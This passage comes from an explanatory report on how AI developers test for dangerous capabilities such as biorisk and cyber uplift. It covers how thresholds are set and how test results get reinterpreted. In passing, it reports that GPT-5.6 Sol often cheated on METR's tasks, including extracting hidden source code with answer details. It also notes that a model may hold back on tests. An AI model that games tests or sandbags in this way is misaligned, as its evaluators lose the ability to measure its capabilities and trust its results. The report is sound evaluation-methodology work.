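In biology, much can depend on the kind of test. One widely discussed scenario is that an amateur uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) reviews how eight AI developers had tested for this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that questions with automatically graded answers made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four of the eight had released no information on whether they ran biorisk tests.

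Some questions are more relevant to the scenario than others. Epoch AI thinks most highly of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in complex laboratory work and uses questions whose answers are meant to be impossible to find online. Expert virologists average about 22% on questions in their own specialties. In another benchmark, the model must find errors that the designers inserted into published laboratory procedures, but Epoch AI points out that a real attacker could read the correct version.

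Epoch AI's main argument is that low scores on these benchmarks are reassuring but high scores are ambiguous, because the questions leave out obstacles in the physical world. OpenAI has given a similar warning about some of its own tests. The obstacles include learning skills that can only be acquired through hands-on work and getting access to a suitable laboratory, which is expensive and hard to do unnoticed. By 2025 most models had reached high scores on most of the public benchmarks, so the results could no longer provide that reassurance.

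The developers' other tests might have filled the gap, but the developers published too little about them for outsiders to tell. Epoch AI accepts that some of this secrecy prevents misuse, but doubts that concern about misuse explains all of it. It also thinks that sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of hands-on skill. It concludes that the tests neither provided strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make such weapons nor ruled it out. It therefore considers Anthropic largely justified in adding stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

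### A trial in a real laboratory

According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties by the summer of 2025. That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues directly tested whether models this good would help beginners with hands-on lab work, a study they report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

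Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and assigned them at random to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks, both groups worked in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

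Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial found no significant difference between the groups. This surprised the specialists and experienced forecasters who had predicted about 27% with AI and 12% without.

Nine successes in total are too few for a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

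Other results suggest that AI gave some help. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. Still, the pooled range suggests that these models, used in this way, are unlikely to give a very large benefit.

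### What the null result means for benchmark scores

The benchmark scores could be accurate despite the trial's results, because a benchmark measures whether a model can answer an expert's question. To benefit from a model in a laboratory, a beginner has to ask a good question, recognise a bad answer and do the work by hand. A beginner can fail at any of these steps, and Hong and colleagues found signs of this. About 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Part of the problem was the models themselves, which often gave wrong answers on one of the central tasks.

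A study without laboratory work gives a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as beginners with only the internet. The models often did better on their own, so the beginners were not getting everything they could from them. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks, but together they suggest that beginners can get a lot of expert knowledge from a model and still struggle to apply it in the laboratory.

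The trial fits Epoch AI's view that a high benchmark score is ambiguous. But a developer can't use it to rule out harm from a new model, because the models in it date from mid-2025 and the beginners had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also has little bearing on a scenario in which a trained biologist uses the model, since an expert can ask better questions and spot the model's mistakes.

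Even this trial leaves out parts of the scenario. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so they tested only one of the two obstacles that Epoch AI describes. The volunteers also never had to combine the tasks into one project. A positive result would also have needed some discounting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future repeat found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Their judgment makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several things that stop people.

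### Tests that serve no scenario

A developer that tests only what its scenarios call for depends heavily on having thought of the right ones. The Frontier Model Forum warns that experts may identify the wrong bottleneck, so a model could fail the test but still help an attacker in a way nobody examined. Two models together might also help an attacker when neither could alone. Broad tests of knowledge and reasoning take few resources and partly protect against such mistakes. The Forum notes that they can reveal jumps in ability that specialised tests miss, and that a developer can run many of them during training.

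A developer who sees a jump in general reasoning on a broad test knows that something has changed, but not who could do harm with it or how. Broad tests can also miss a new kind of ability. A model that has just learned to operate a computer may score no higher on written questions. The Forum therefore recommends asking experts whether the new ability changes the threat, even when the scores look ordinary.

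In a traceability matrix, a broad test looks like an orphan because neither is linked to a harm scenario. To avoid confusion, the developer can record that the test is exploratory, how large a jump in score would prompt a closer look, and who would investigate. If that person finds that the model has an ability some attacker now lacks, the developer should write the missing scenario and choose a test for it.

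## Setting the scores that count as concerning

After choosing its tests, a developer has to decide which scores would be concerning. In principle, it decides how much risk to tolerate, uses that to set a capability threshold, and then derives the score threshold from the capability threshold. At present, all three steps depend heavily on judgment.

### From tolerated risk to a capability threshold

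Regulators in older industries often state the tolerated risk as a number. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator considers a plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare such limits, which they call risk thresholds, and encourage AI developers to experiment with their own. For example, a developer might limit how much its model may increase the yearly chance that criminals cause a billion dollars of damage.

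To set a capability threshold from the risk limit, the developer maps how the model's abilities could lead to the harm. It then looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards.

Before choosing a number, the developer has to decide what it covers. American regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers (flying debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total barely changed, but a launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and almost none from the other two would fail under the old rule and pass under the new one. The developer also has to decide what period the number covers, because a limit on harm within 12 months would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

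The developer also needs a baseline, because people already commit cyberattacks without AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two approaches. In 2025, Anthropic measured a model's risk before safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared a model with the tools available at the time. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep". Suppose a model may add at most one percentage point to the existing risk, and five developers in turn release models that each add 0.8 points. All five have kept within the limit, but the risk has risen by four points. A fixed baseline would show the whole increase, though it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors take fewer precautions.

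Other industries give little guidance on how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to make this choice for AI, and the Frontier Model Forum thinks it requires public discussion. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers use risk thresholds to inform their capability thresholds, but not to determine them. Estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, and a developer that must stay under a strict limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

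Published capability thresholds show little of this reasoning. In the 2025 frameworks that Jackson and colleagues compare, Google's cyber threshold refers to "sufficient uplift" and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift". Magic, a smaller developer, had a more specific threshold among its own, which a model would meet if it cut an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold. A tester could use that number, but it does not by itself establish a level of risk, because the additional harm depends on how many attackers the present cost deters.

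### Asking experts what a score means

No formula converts a test score into a level of risk, so several groups of researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, looked at one stage of an attack, in which criminals who have tricked their way into a large company try to create and install working malware. They told cybersecurity experts that the criminals would succeed 25% of the time without AI, and showed the experts five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest of these five in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with help from an AI model that could solve that puzzle but no harder one.

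The estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Much of the spread came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. On the fourth puzzle, the final estimates were 55–60% in one group and 33% in the other. The more worried group thought many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model, while the other thought real malware development is much messier than a self-contained puzzle. If a developer tolerated a success rate of up to 50%, the more worried group would have set the score threshold at the fourth puzzle, and the other group would have seen no reason for concern there.

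These groups are very small. Only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what was asked. But a larger panel might well split the same way, because the experts disagreed about what solving a puzzle shows. As the researchers point out, building more puzzles of this kind would not resolve that disagreement.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine kinds of attack. For each one, they estimated the expected yearly damage as

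number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

The researchers estimated each of the four factors without AI and again for models at different levels on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of real security flaws. Multiplying the factors can reveal an increase that is easy to miss when looking at each one separately. If a model raised each factor by half, the individual changes might not look alarming, but the expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

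The method requires a lot of expert time. The scenario of a ransomware attack on a small firm has ten factors, each estimated at five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give 50 estimates and then do a second round. Of the 43 experts the researchers approached, nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts gave probabilities similar to the human panel's but much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. As a result, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated panel's.

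In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs, although neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. That estimate probably reflects the simulated experts' general impression of AI more than any benchmark score. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they published the numbers so that critics could identify which estimates they dispute, which seems a good reason.

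In later research on such estimates, *Scalable Delphi* (2026) develops a way to evaluate simulated panels, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) asks how developers can combine test results with incident reports, usage data and trials on people.

In biology, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* connects a test score to a level of risk. The institute asked 46 experts to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. A developer that would tolerate an increase of at most half a percentage point could conclude that it must set its threshold below that team's score.

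Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that later that year another panel put the chance of a similar outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, the same as the original figure without the advance in AI. The panels and the exact questions differed, so this doesn't prove that the first panel was wrong, but it does suggest that 1.5% was a shaky basis for a threshold. Members of the second panel also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

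### Comparing the model with people

A simpler method is to base the threshold on human performance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a score below that of human experts as a natural threshold for ruling out a risk. This works best when the scenario requires help as good as an expert's. An amateur with no expert to consult might still gain a lot from a model somewhat worse than an expert. The developer also has to say which experts it means. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a model could easily beat the average virologist but lose to the best team.

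A more cautious threshold is the score of a novice with internet access. A model that scores no higher would give such a person little extra help, so a score in this range is convincing grounds for ruling out the risk. But a model that outscores most virologists on written questions is far above this threshold, so few current models would fall below it. Beating a novice is also weak evidence of danger, since most novices could not carry out the harmful project either.

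Measured uplift is closer to the harm because it shows how much better people do with the model. In the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected, the median chance of an outbreak was 0.7% if 25% of beginners with AI succeeded in a future laboratory trial, and 1.3% if 50% did. A developer could use these forecasts to choose the success rate that counts as concerning.

An uplift threshold should include the absolute increase as well as the ratio. Raising beginners' success from 1% to 5% and raising it from 10% to 50% are both fivefold uplifts, but the second helps ten times as many extra people succeed. The developer also shouldn't rule out concerning uplift just because a trial found no significant difference, since a trial with very few participants would nearly always find none. The whole plausible range for the uplift has to lie below the threshold. In the laboratory trial by Hong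 and colleagues, the range for the main result included a doubling of the success rate.

The developer can also set an early-warning score below the one it considers concerning. The margin between them gives the developer time to prepare safeguards and allows for users finding better ways to draw out the model's abilities after release. If the best scores rise by three points a month and new safeguards take four months to build, the margin should be at least 12 points, plus any allowance for measurement error. The EU's Code of Practice also requires a safety margin.

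Progress can be much faster than that. According to Murray and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later the same year, solved at least 55%. A margin of ten points would have been too small to cover that increase. Equal increases in score may also represent unequal increases in danger. In the malware study, several experts considered the two hardest puzzles to be on a different level from the others, so a model one puzzle short of them may have been much closer to the threshold than its score suggested.

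### Separate lines for rule-in and rule-out

Suppose a model answers 20 of 40 questions correctly on a test where experts average 60%. Its score of 50% is below the experts' average, but the 40 questions are only a sample of the possible questions. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 35% to 65%. Because that range includes 60%, a developer can't conclude from this result that the model falls short of expert level.

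To rule out that the model is as good as the average expert, the developer needs the top of the interval to be below 60%, so the model must answer 17 or fewer questions correctly. To show that the model is better than the average expert, the bottom of the interval must be above 60%, which takes at least 31 correct answers. Scores from 18 to 30 are inconclusive. A longer test would narrow this inconclusive range. A model that got 50 out of 100 would have an interval of about 40% to just under 60%, which is barely enough to rule it out. These thresholds assume that the experts' average is exact. If only a few experts took the test, their average is uncertain too, and the inconclusive range should be wider.

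Even with a perfectly precise score, the two thresholds would differ because no test matches the real task exactly. If a test is easier than the real task, a model that fails it would probably fail the real task too, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the model could do the real task. The reverse is true of a harder test. The same test is therefore rarely good for showing both that a model can do the task and that it can't.

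There may also be several routes to the same harm. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, from Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), treats a model as posing a risk if it has all the abilities needed for any one route. Ruling out the risk therefore requires showing that, for each route, the model lacks at least one necessary ability. In the hospital scenario, a model that cannot get past the network's monitoring might still be able to find an unknown flaw that lets the group avoid the monitoring. A low score on the practice network would rule out only the route that the test covers.

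A developer that wrongly rules a capability in spends money on unnecessary safeguards and restricts legitimate users, while one that wrongly rules it out may release a dangerous model with too little protection. A developer that considers the second mistake much worse should demand stronger evidence before ruling a capability out, and should treat results between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds as a reason for precautions.

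### The number of attempts

A threshold also has to state how many attempts the model gets. If a model solves a task in 10% of single attempts, it has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). A developer could truthfully report either figure, but only the second would exceed a 50% threshold. Some of the experts in the malware study were unsure whether saying a model "can solve" a puzzle meant that it did so every time or just once, and in one attempt or several.

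The table shows how quickly small success rates add up over repeated attempts, and how many failures in a row a developer would need to see to rule each rate out. Under the common standard used here, a developer can rule out a rate if a model with that rate would have less than a 5% chance of failing that many times in a row.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | Failures in a row needed to rule out this rate |
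|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | Almost 100% | 9 |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |

Under the rule in the hospital example (three successes in ten attempts for a rule-in, none for a rule-out), the developer would rule in a model that succeeds 10% of the time in only about 7% of tests and rule it out in roughly a third. Yet a group that used this model against ten hospitals would probably get into at least one. If the group can try many hospitals, the developer needs more attempts or a stricter rule.

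The right number of attempts depends on the scenario. An attacker can run a program hundreds of times with little effort or expense and usually sees at once whether it has worked. A failed attempt to grow a virus may waste weeks and scarce materials, so the success rate in a single attempt is more informative.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. A model that solves 10% of attempts across a set of tasks may always solve one task in ten and never solve the others. More attempts would then make no difference. The developer can check for this by reporting results for each task separately.

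Irregular suggests a way to turn the results of repeated attempts into a single difficulty level. Testers group tasks by difficulty, run each one several times and plot the success rate against difficulty. They fix a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and record the difficulty at which the model's success rate falls to it. Choosing 50% would give the same model a lower level, so the chosen rate is part of the threshold, and the developer should use the harm scenario to justify it.

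### The form of the question

The format of a test can change the score and even hide an improvement. For its report on o3, OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress in troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. According to Reed and colleagues, when SecureBio later tested both models this way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

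OpenAI had used an early version with a slightly different set of questions, so the format may not explain all of the drop in scores. But the nine-point gap between the models appeared only in the harder version. A developer whose rule called for further study after any five-point rise would have done that study only if it had used the harder version. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

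The format matters just as much for the comparison with people. The virologists averaged 22% on the harder version. Comparing that with o3's 59% on the easier version makes the model look almost three times as good as the experts, when its score on the harder version was twice theirs. o3 beat the experts either way, but a weaker model could seem to pass an expert-level threshold only because it took an easier test. The threshold should therefore specify the version of the test, and the people and the model should both take that version.

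### When models reach the top of a test

A test is saturated when models have reached the highest score they can realistically get on it. That score may be well below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or the answer key contains errors. Reed and colleagues suggest that saturation of the easier version may explain why o1 and o3 both scored 59%.

The strongest models all score above the threshold on a saturated test, so it can no longer rule out a capability in them or show how far above the threshold they are. The experts' estimate of a 40–65% chance of success with malware was for a model that can only just solve the hardest puzzles they were shown. A far more capable model could get the same score, so if the experts' reasoning was sound, their estimate is a minimum for models with that score.

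A top score counts as a rule-in if the developer's argument for the test showed that only a model with the dangerous ability could score so high. The developer can then focus its testing elsewhere. If the test covered only written knowledge, even a perfect score is ambiguous, and the developer needs a different kind of test. A saturated test can still serve as a check on the testing itself. If a new model scores far below its predecessor, it probably refused to answer, had broken tools or was holding back.

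Testers can make a test harder to leave room for higher scores. They can require every correct answer, as SecureBio does, or remove the answer choices, as OpenAI did with ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures. They can also allow fewer attempts or add harder tasks. Murray and colleagues recommend rating each task's difficulty, for example by the time the fastest human team needed, so that testers can see where a new task belongs on the scale. Time is an imperfect measure, since a task may take a long time only because it is tedious.

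The best time to introduce a harder test is while models still score below the ceiling of the old one. The developer can then run some models on both tests and use the paired scores to work out which score on the new test corresponds to the old threshold. If the developer waits until a model has hit the ceiling, it will have to choose a new threshold, or reinterpret the old test, when it already knows the result.

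## Fixing how results will be read before they arrive

A bad result can delay a release or require expensive safeguards, so once a developer has seen a model's score, it has a stake in what the score means. The main failure in going from result to finding is post-hoc reinterpretation, in which the developer changes what a result counts as showing after seeing it. This need not involve dishonesty. Testers have good reason to look for a fault in the test when a score is alarming, and most tests have one, but they rarely look as hard when the score is reassuring.

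### Five forms of reinterpretation

In the hospital example, the developer decided in advance that completing three intrusions in ten attempts would show that the model had the capability. The model completed four. The table lists five ways the developer could still avoid that finding, each with a reason that might be good.

| Form | What the developer does with the four successes | Possible good reason |
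|---|---|---|
| Moving the line | Raises the score threshold from three successes to five | The experts who chose three now think it was too low |
| Changing the scoring rule | Stops counting two intrusions that set off an alarm, which leaves two | Hospital staff might have responded to the alarm |
| Calling the test uninformative | Sets the result aside because the practice network was too easy | The network did lack some common defences |
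| Substituting other evidence | Asks its own security staff whether the model could do this, and relies on their answer | The staff have watched the model work on many more tasks |
| Dropping the test | Leaves the test out of the system card | A newer test covers the same ability |

If the developer published its original rule, readers can see the first four changes and argue about the reasons for them, but they may never learn that a test was dropped. A developer can also accept the finding and then weaken the safeguards it requires, but that is a fault in the next link.

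### What the freedom to choose does to the evidence

Suppose a model is dangerous, and the developer has five defensible scoring rules, each with a 20% chance of wrongly clearing it. Committing to one rule in advance keeps the chance of error at 20%. But a developer that looks at all five results and reports the most favourable one will clear the model unless every rule flags it as dangerous. If the rules err independently, the chance that all five flag it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the developer clears the model about 67% of the time.

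Real scoring rules usually draw on the same data, so they tend to err together. If all five always agreed, choosing among them would make no difference and the figure would stay at 20%. If they agreed completely for half of all dangerous models and were independent for the other half, the figure would be about 44%.

Readers also learn less from a favourable finding if the developer can choose the rule after seeing the results. Suppose that each rule clears 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, and that a reader initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If the developer fixed one rule in advance and the model passed, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 50% to 18% (0.2 / 1.1). If the developer could choose among five independent rules afterwards, the chance falls only to 40%, because nearly every safe model and most dangerous ones would pass at least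 one rule.

The developer could instead commit to clearing a model only if all five rules clear it. This policy would clear almost no dangerous models, but about 41% of safe models would fail at least one rule. A developer might reasonably prefer a less strict policy, as long as it chooses that policy before the results arrive.

### Anthropic's biology tests

LAB-Bench is a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology. Anthropic used four of its parts and set the threshold at human-level scores on all four. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* described the benchmark as saturated and no longer valid for ruling a capability out. The card for the next models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, restated the threshold and reported that Opus 4 had reached human level on three of the four parts and that Sonnet 4 was nearing it. Its account of the test did not mention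 saturation, so someone reading only that card would conclude that both models had fallen short on a test that could still rule the capability out. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, by the writer of the website AI Lab Watch, points out the omission.

LAB-Bench probably had little effect on the decision. Anthropic could not rule out the weapons capability in Opus 4 and gave that model stronger safeguards anyway. For Sonnet 4, Anthropic also had reports from expert testers and a trial with volunteers. But it did not say which tests the finding on Sonnet 4 depended on, so readers cannot be sure how much LAB-Bench mattered.

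In these cards, a test can be called "saturated" even when models could still score much higher on it. In one software test, a model writes a program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic's threshold was success in 20% of trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in four of 30. Opus 4 then succeeded in 15 of 46 and Sonnet 4 in eight of 29, and Anthropic declared the test saturated and no longer valid as a rule-out. Both models still failed about two-thirds or more of their trials. They had crossed the threshold, but calling the test saturated makes this sound like a finding about the test. Anthropic did report the crossing in the same passage, so an attentive reader can tell what happened.

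Anthropic also changed how it read results on long virology tasks, for which it had set two thresholds. A score below 50% would rule the capability out, a score above 80% would rule it in, and anything between would require further evaluation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, and Anthropic concluded that the test could not settle the question either way. Sonnet 4 scored 55% on one version of the tasks and 63.5% on another, also between the thresholds, but Anthropic described it as remaining below the rule-in threshold. That is true, but it doesn't help rule the capability out, which required a score below 50%.

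Anthropic has also been more cautious than its own thresholds required. In a trial where volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, it considered the risk acceptable if people with the model scored at most 2.8 times as high as people without it. People using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high, but Anthropic judged this too close to the threshold to rule out a dangerous capability.

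### The rule of ten attempts

Anthropic once planned to count a task in its autonomy tests as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because it reasoned that someone could probably improve a model with a 10% success rate until it succeeded much more often. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models, Anthropic instead set the threshold at an average success rate above 50% over ten runs, in a test where the models tried to fix 42 difficult bugs from real software projects. Neither system card's account of this test mentions the earlier rule.

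Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of the 42 problems, or about 40%, which was below the threshold. To pass a 50% threshold under the old rule, it would have needed to solve only 22 problems at least once in ten attempts. It seems likely that it did, unless it solved almost exactly the same problems every time.

Using the average is defensible because Anthropic's capability threshold was about doing such tasks reliably, and a model that succeeds once in ten attempts is not reliable. The other rule is defensible too, so the choice between them should come before the scores. That choice mattered more than usual for Opus 4, because the bug-fixing test was the only one of its two tests for this ability where it stayed below the line.

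### The staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's finding in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research rested primarily on a survey of 16 of its own employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had already listed a staff survey in the Claude 4 card as one of three tests for this capability, alongside two sets of automated research tasks. By the time it assessed Opus 4.6, models had saturated most of the automated tests. Anthropic had therefore chosen the survey as a test before it saw the results for Opus 4.6, but it was relying on the survey much more than before, at a time when the other tests could no longer rule the capability out.

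The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen that answer while putting the chance at 30%, which would hardly rule the capability out.

Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But even a neutral follow-up with only those five can change the count in only one direction, because anyone who had misread the question and answered "unlikely"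 got no chance to correct their answer. Contacting all 16, or a random sample, would have avoided the problem.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was too weak to show this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a scientific field. Anthropic could not have used the evidence from public use when deciding whether to release the model. For future surveys, METR recommends more participants, neutral wording, and an answer option for chances below 1%.

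Anthropic has since moved further away from fixed thresholds. *Section 2*, an outside summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a shift in emphasis from ruling capabilities in or out to assessing overall risk. This may be unavoidable when the best models score near the maximum on many of the tests. It also makes reinterpretation harder to detect, because an overall judgment has no single threshold that a reader can check for changes.

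### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Clear cases at OpenAI and Google DeepMind are harder to find, partly because in 2025 they published fewer thresholds to compare with their results. OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. It described the first as "reaching saturation", and on the other three the model matched or beat experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. The AI Lab Watch critique objects that OpenAI did not explain how it reached this conclusion or what results would have changed it. Readers therefore could not check whether OpenAI had reinterpreted its results, though the missing explanation doesn't show that it did.

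OpenAI's cyber finding had the same weakness. The company considered its models safe partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level security challenges. That wording could fit almost any score, including that of its Deep Research system, which solved 70% of the challenges without internet access.

Google DeepMind's clearest change to its scoring made its model look more capable. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, the company first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, using one attempt per task, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. The correction was welcome, but it shows that the choice of scoring rule can hide much of a model's capability.

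### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of scoring rule made an even larger difference when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It published the time horizon under three scoring rules.

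| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Someone could have used the first figure to call the model unremarkable or the second to call it alarming.

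None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting the attempt as a success overstates its ability if it cheated because it couldn't. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR applied its standing rule, showed how much the result depended on that rule, and did not treat any of the numbers as a robust measurement. This is much better than publishing only the 11.3-hour figure, which METR could have defended as its normal practice.

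METR still had to reach a finding, so it relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and therefore did not believe that the model met OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. METR was open about using this other evidence, and its conclusion is plausible. But the trend is weak evidence, because one purpose of testing a model is to find out whether it has departed from the trend.

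### When a change is fair

Sometimes a developer should change how it interprets a test. On two of six computational biology tasks, many outputs from the Claude 4 models scored above the lower threshold, which outside experts had helped set. Anthropic found that models could get very high scores by searching the literature or recalling published results. The harm scenario involved analysing new pathogens, for which there would be no published answer. Anthropic therefore gave the high scores less weight, for a specific reason that anyone with the transcripts could check.

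A developer can also apply a badly chosen threshold consistently. To reach Anthropic's threshold on its 33 questions about biological weapons, a model had to match or beat experts on more than 80% of them, or at least 27. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, which put it "well below the threshold of concern". But a model as good as the experts would beat them on only about half the questions, so 17 is roughly what an equal would score. If the worry is a novice with access to expert help, the threshold is much too high. Anthropic used the same threshold in both cards, but lowering it would have been a clear improvement, even after Anthropic had seen the scores.

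A reader can judge whether a change is fair by checking four things.

1. The developer dates it. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a web research test, from 74.72% to 74.01%. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model gives the date, both scores and the section affected. This was a small correction to an ordinary benchmark, but developers could use the same format for safety tests.

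2. The developer explains it in enough detail for others to disagree. The BrowseComp entry attributes the change to better detection of cheating, which found nine more solutions that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic marked them as wrong instead of running the test again.

3. The developer applies it to earlier models too. When the consulting firm Deloitte updated its grading rubric for the weapons-planning trial, Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result under the new rubric as well. The figure was 1.53, compared with 2.1 before. Without it, readers would have underestimated the improvement from that model to Opus 4, at 2.53. However, Anthropic kept the old limit of 2.8 with the stricter rubric. If the old rubric would have raised Opus 4's figure in the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5, above the limit.

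4. The developer looks just as hard for faults that make a model seem safer than it is. Cheating and leaked answers push scores up, while poor elicitation pushes them down. On part of a research engineering benchmark, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although METR had previously got 0.51 from an older Claude model on the same part. Anthropic noted that infrastructure differences made its scores "not directly comparable" to METR's. A gap that large deserves as much investigation as a suspiciously high score.

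Readers can check the fourth point best over many revisions. If each revision in a fair process were equally likely to raise or lower concern, the chance that six in a row would lower it is about 1.6%. Real faults aren't evenly divided between those two directions, so such a run proves nothing by itself, but it would justify asking the developer which faults it looks for.

### Stating what would change the finding

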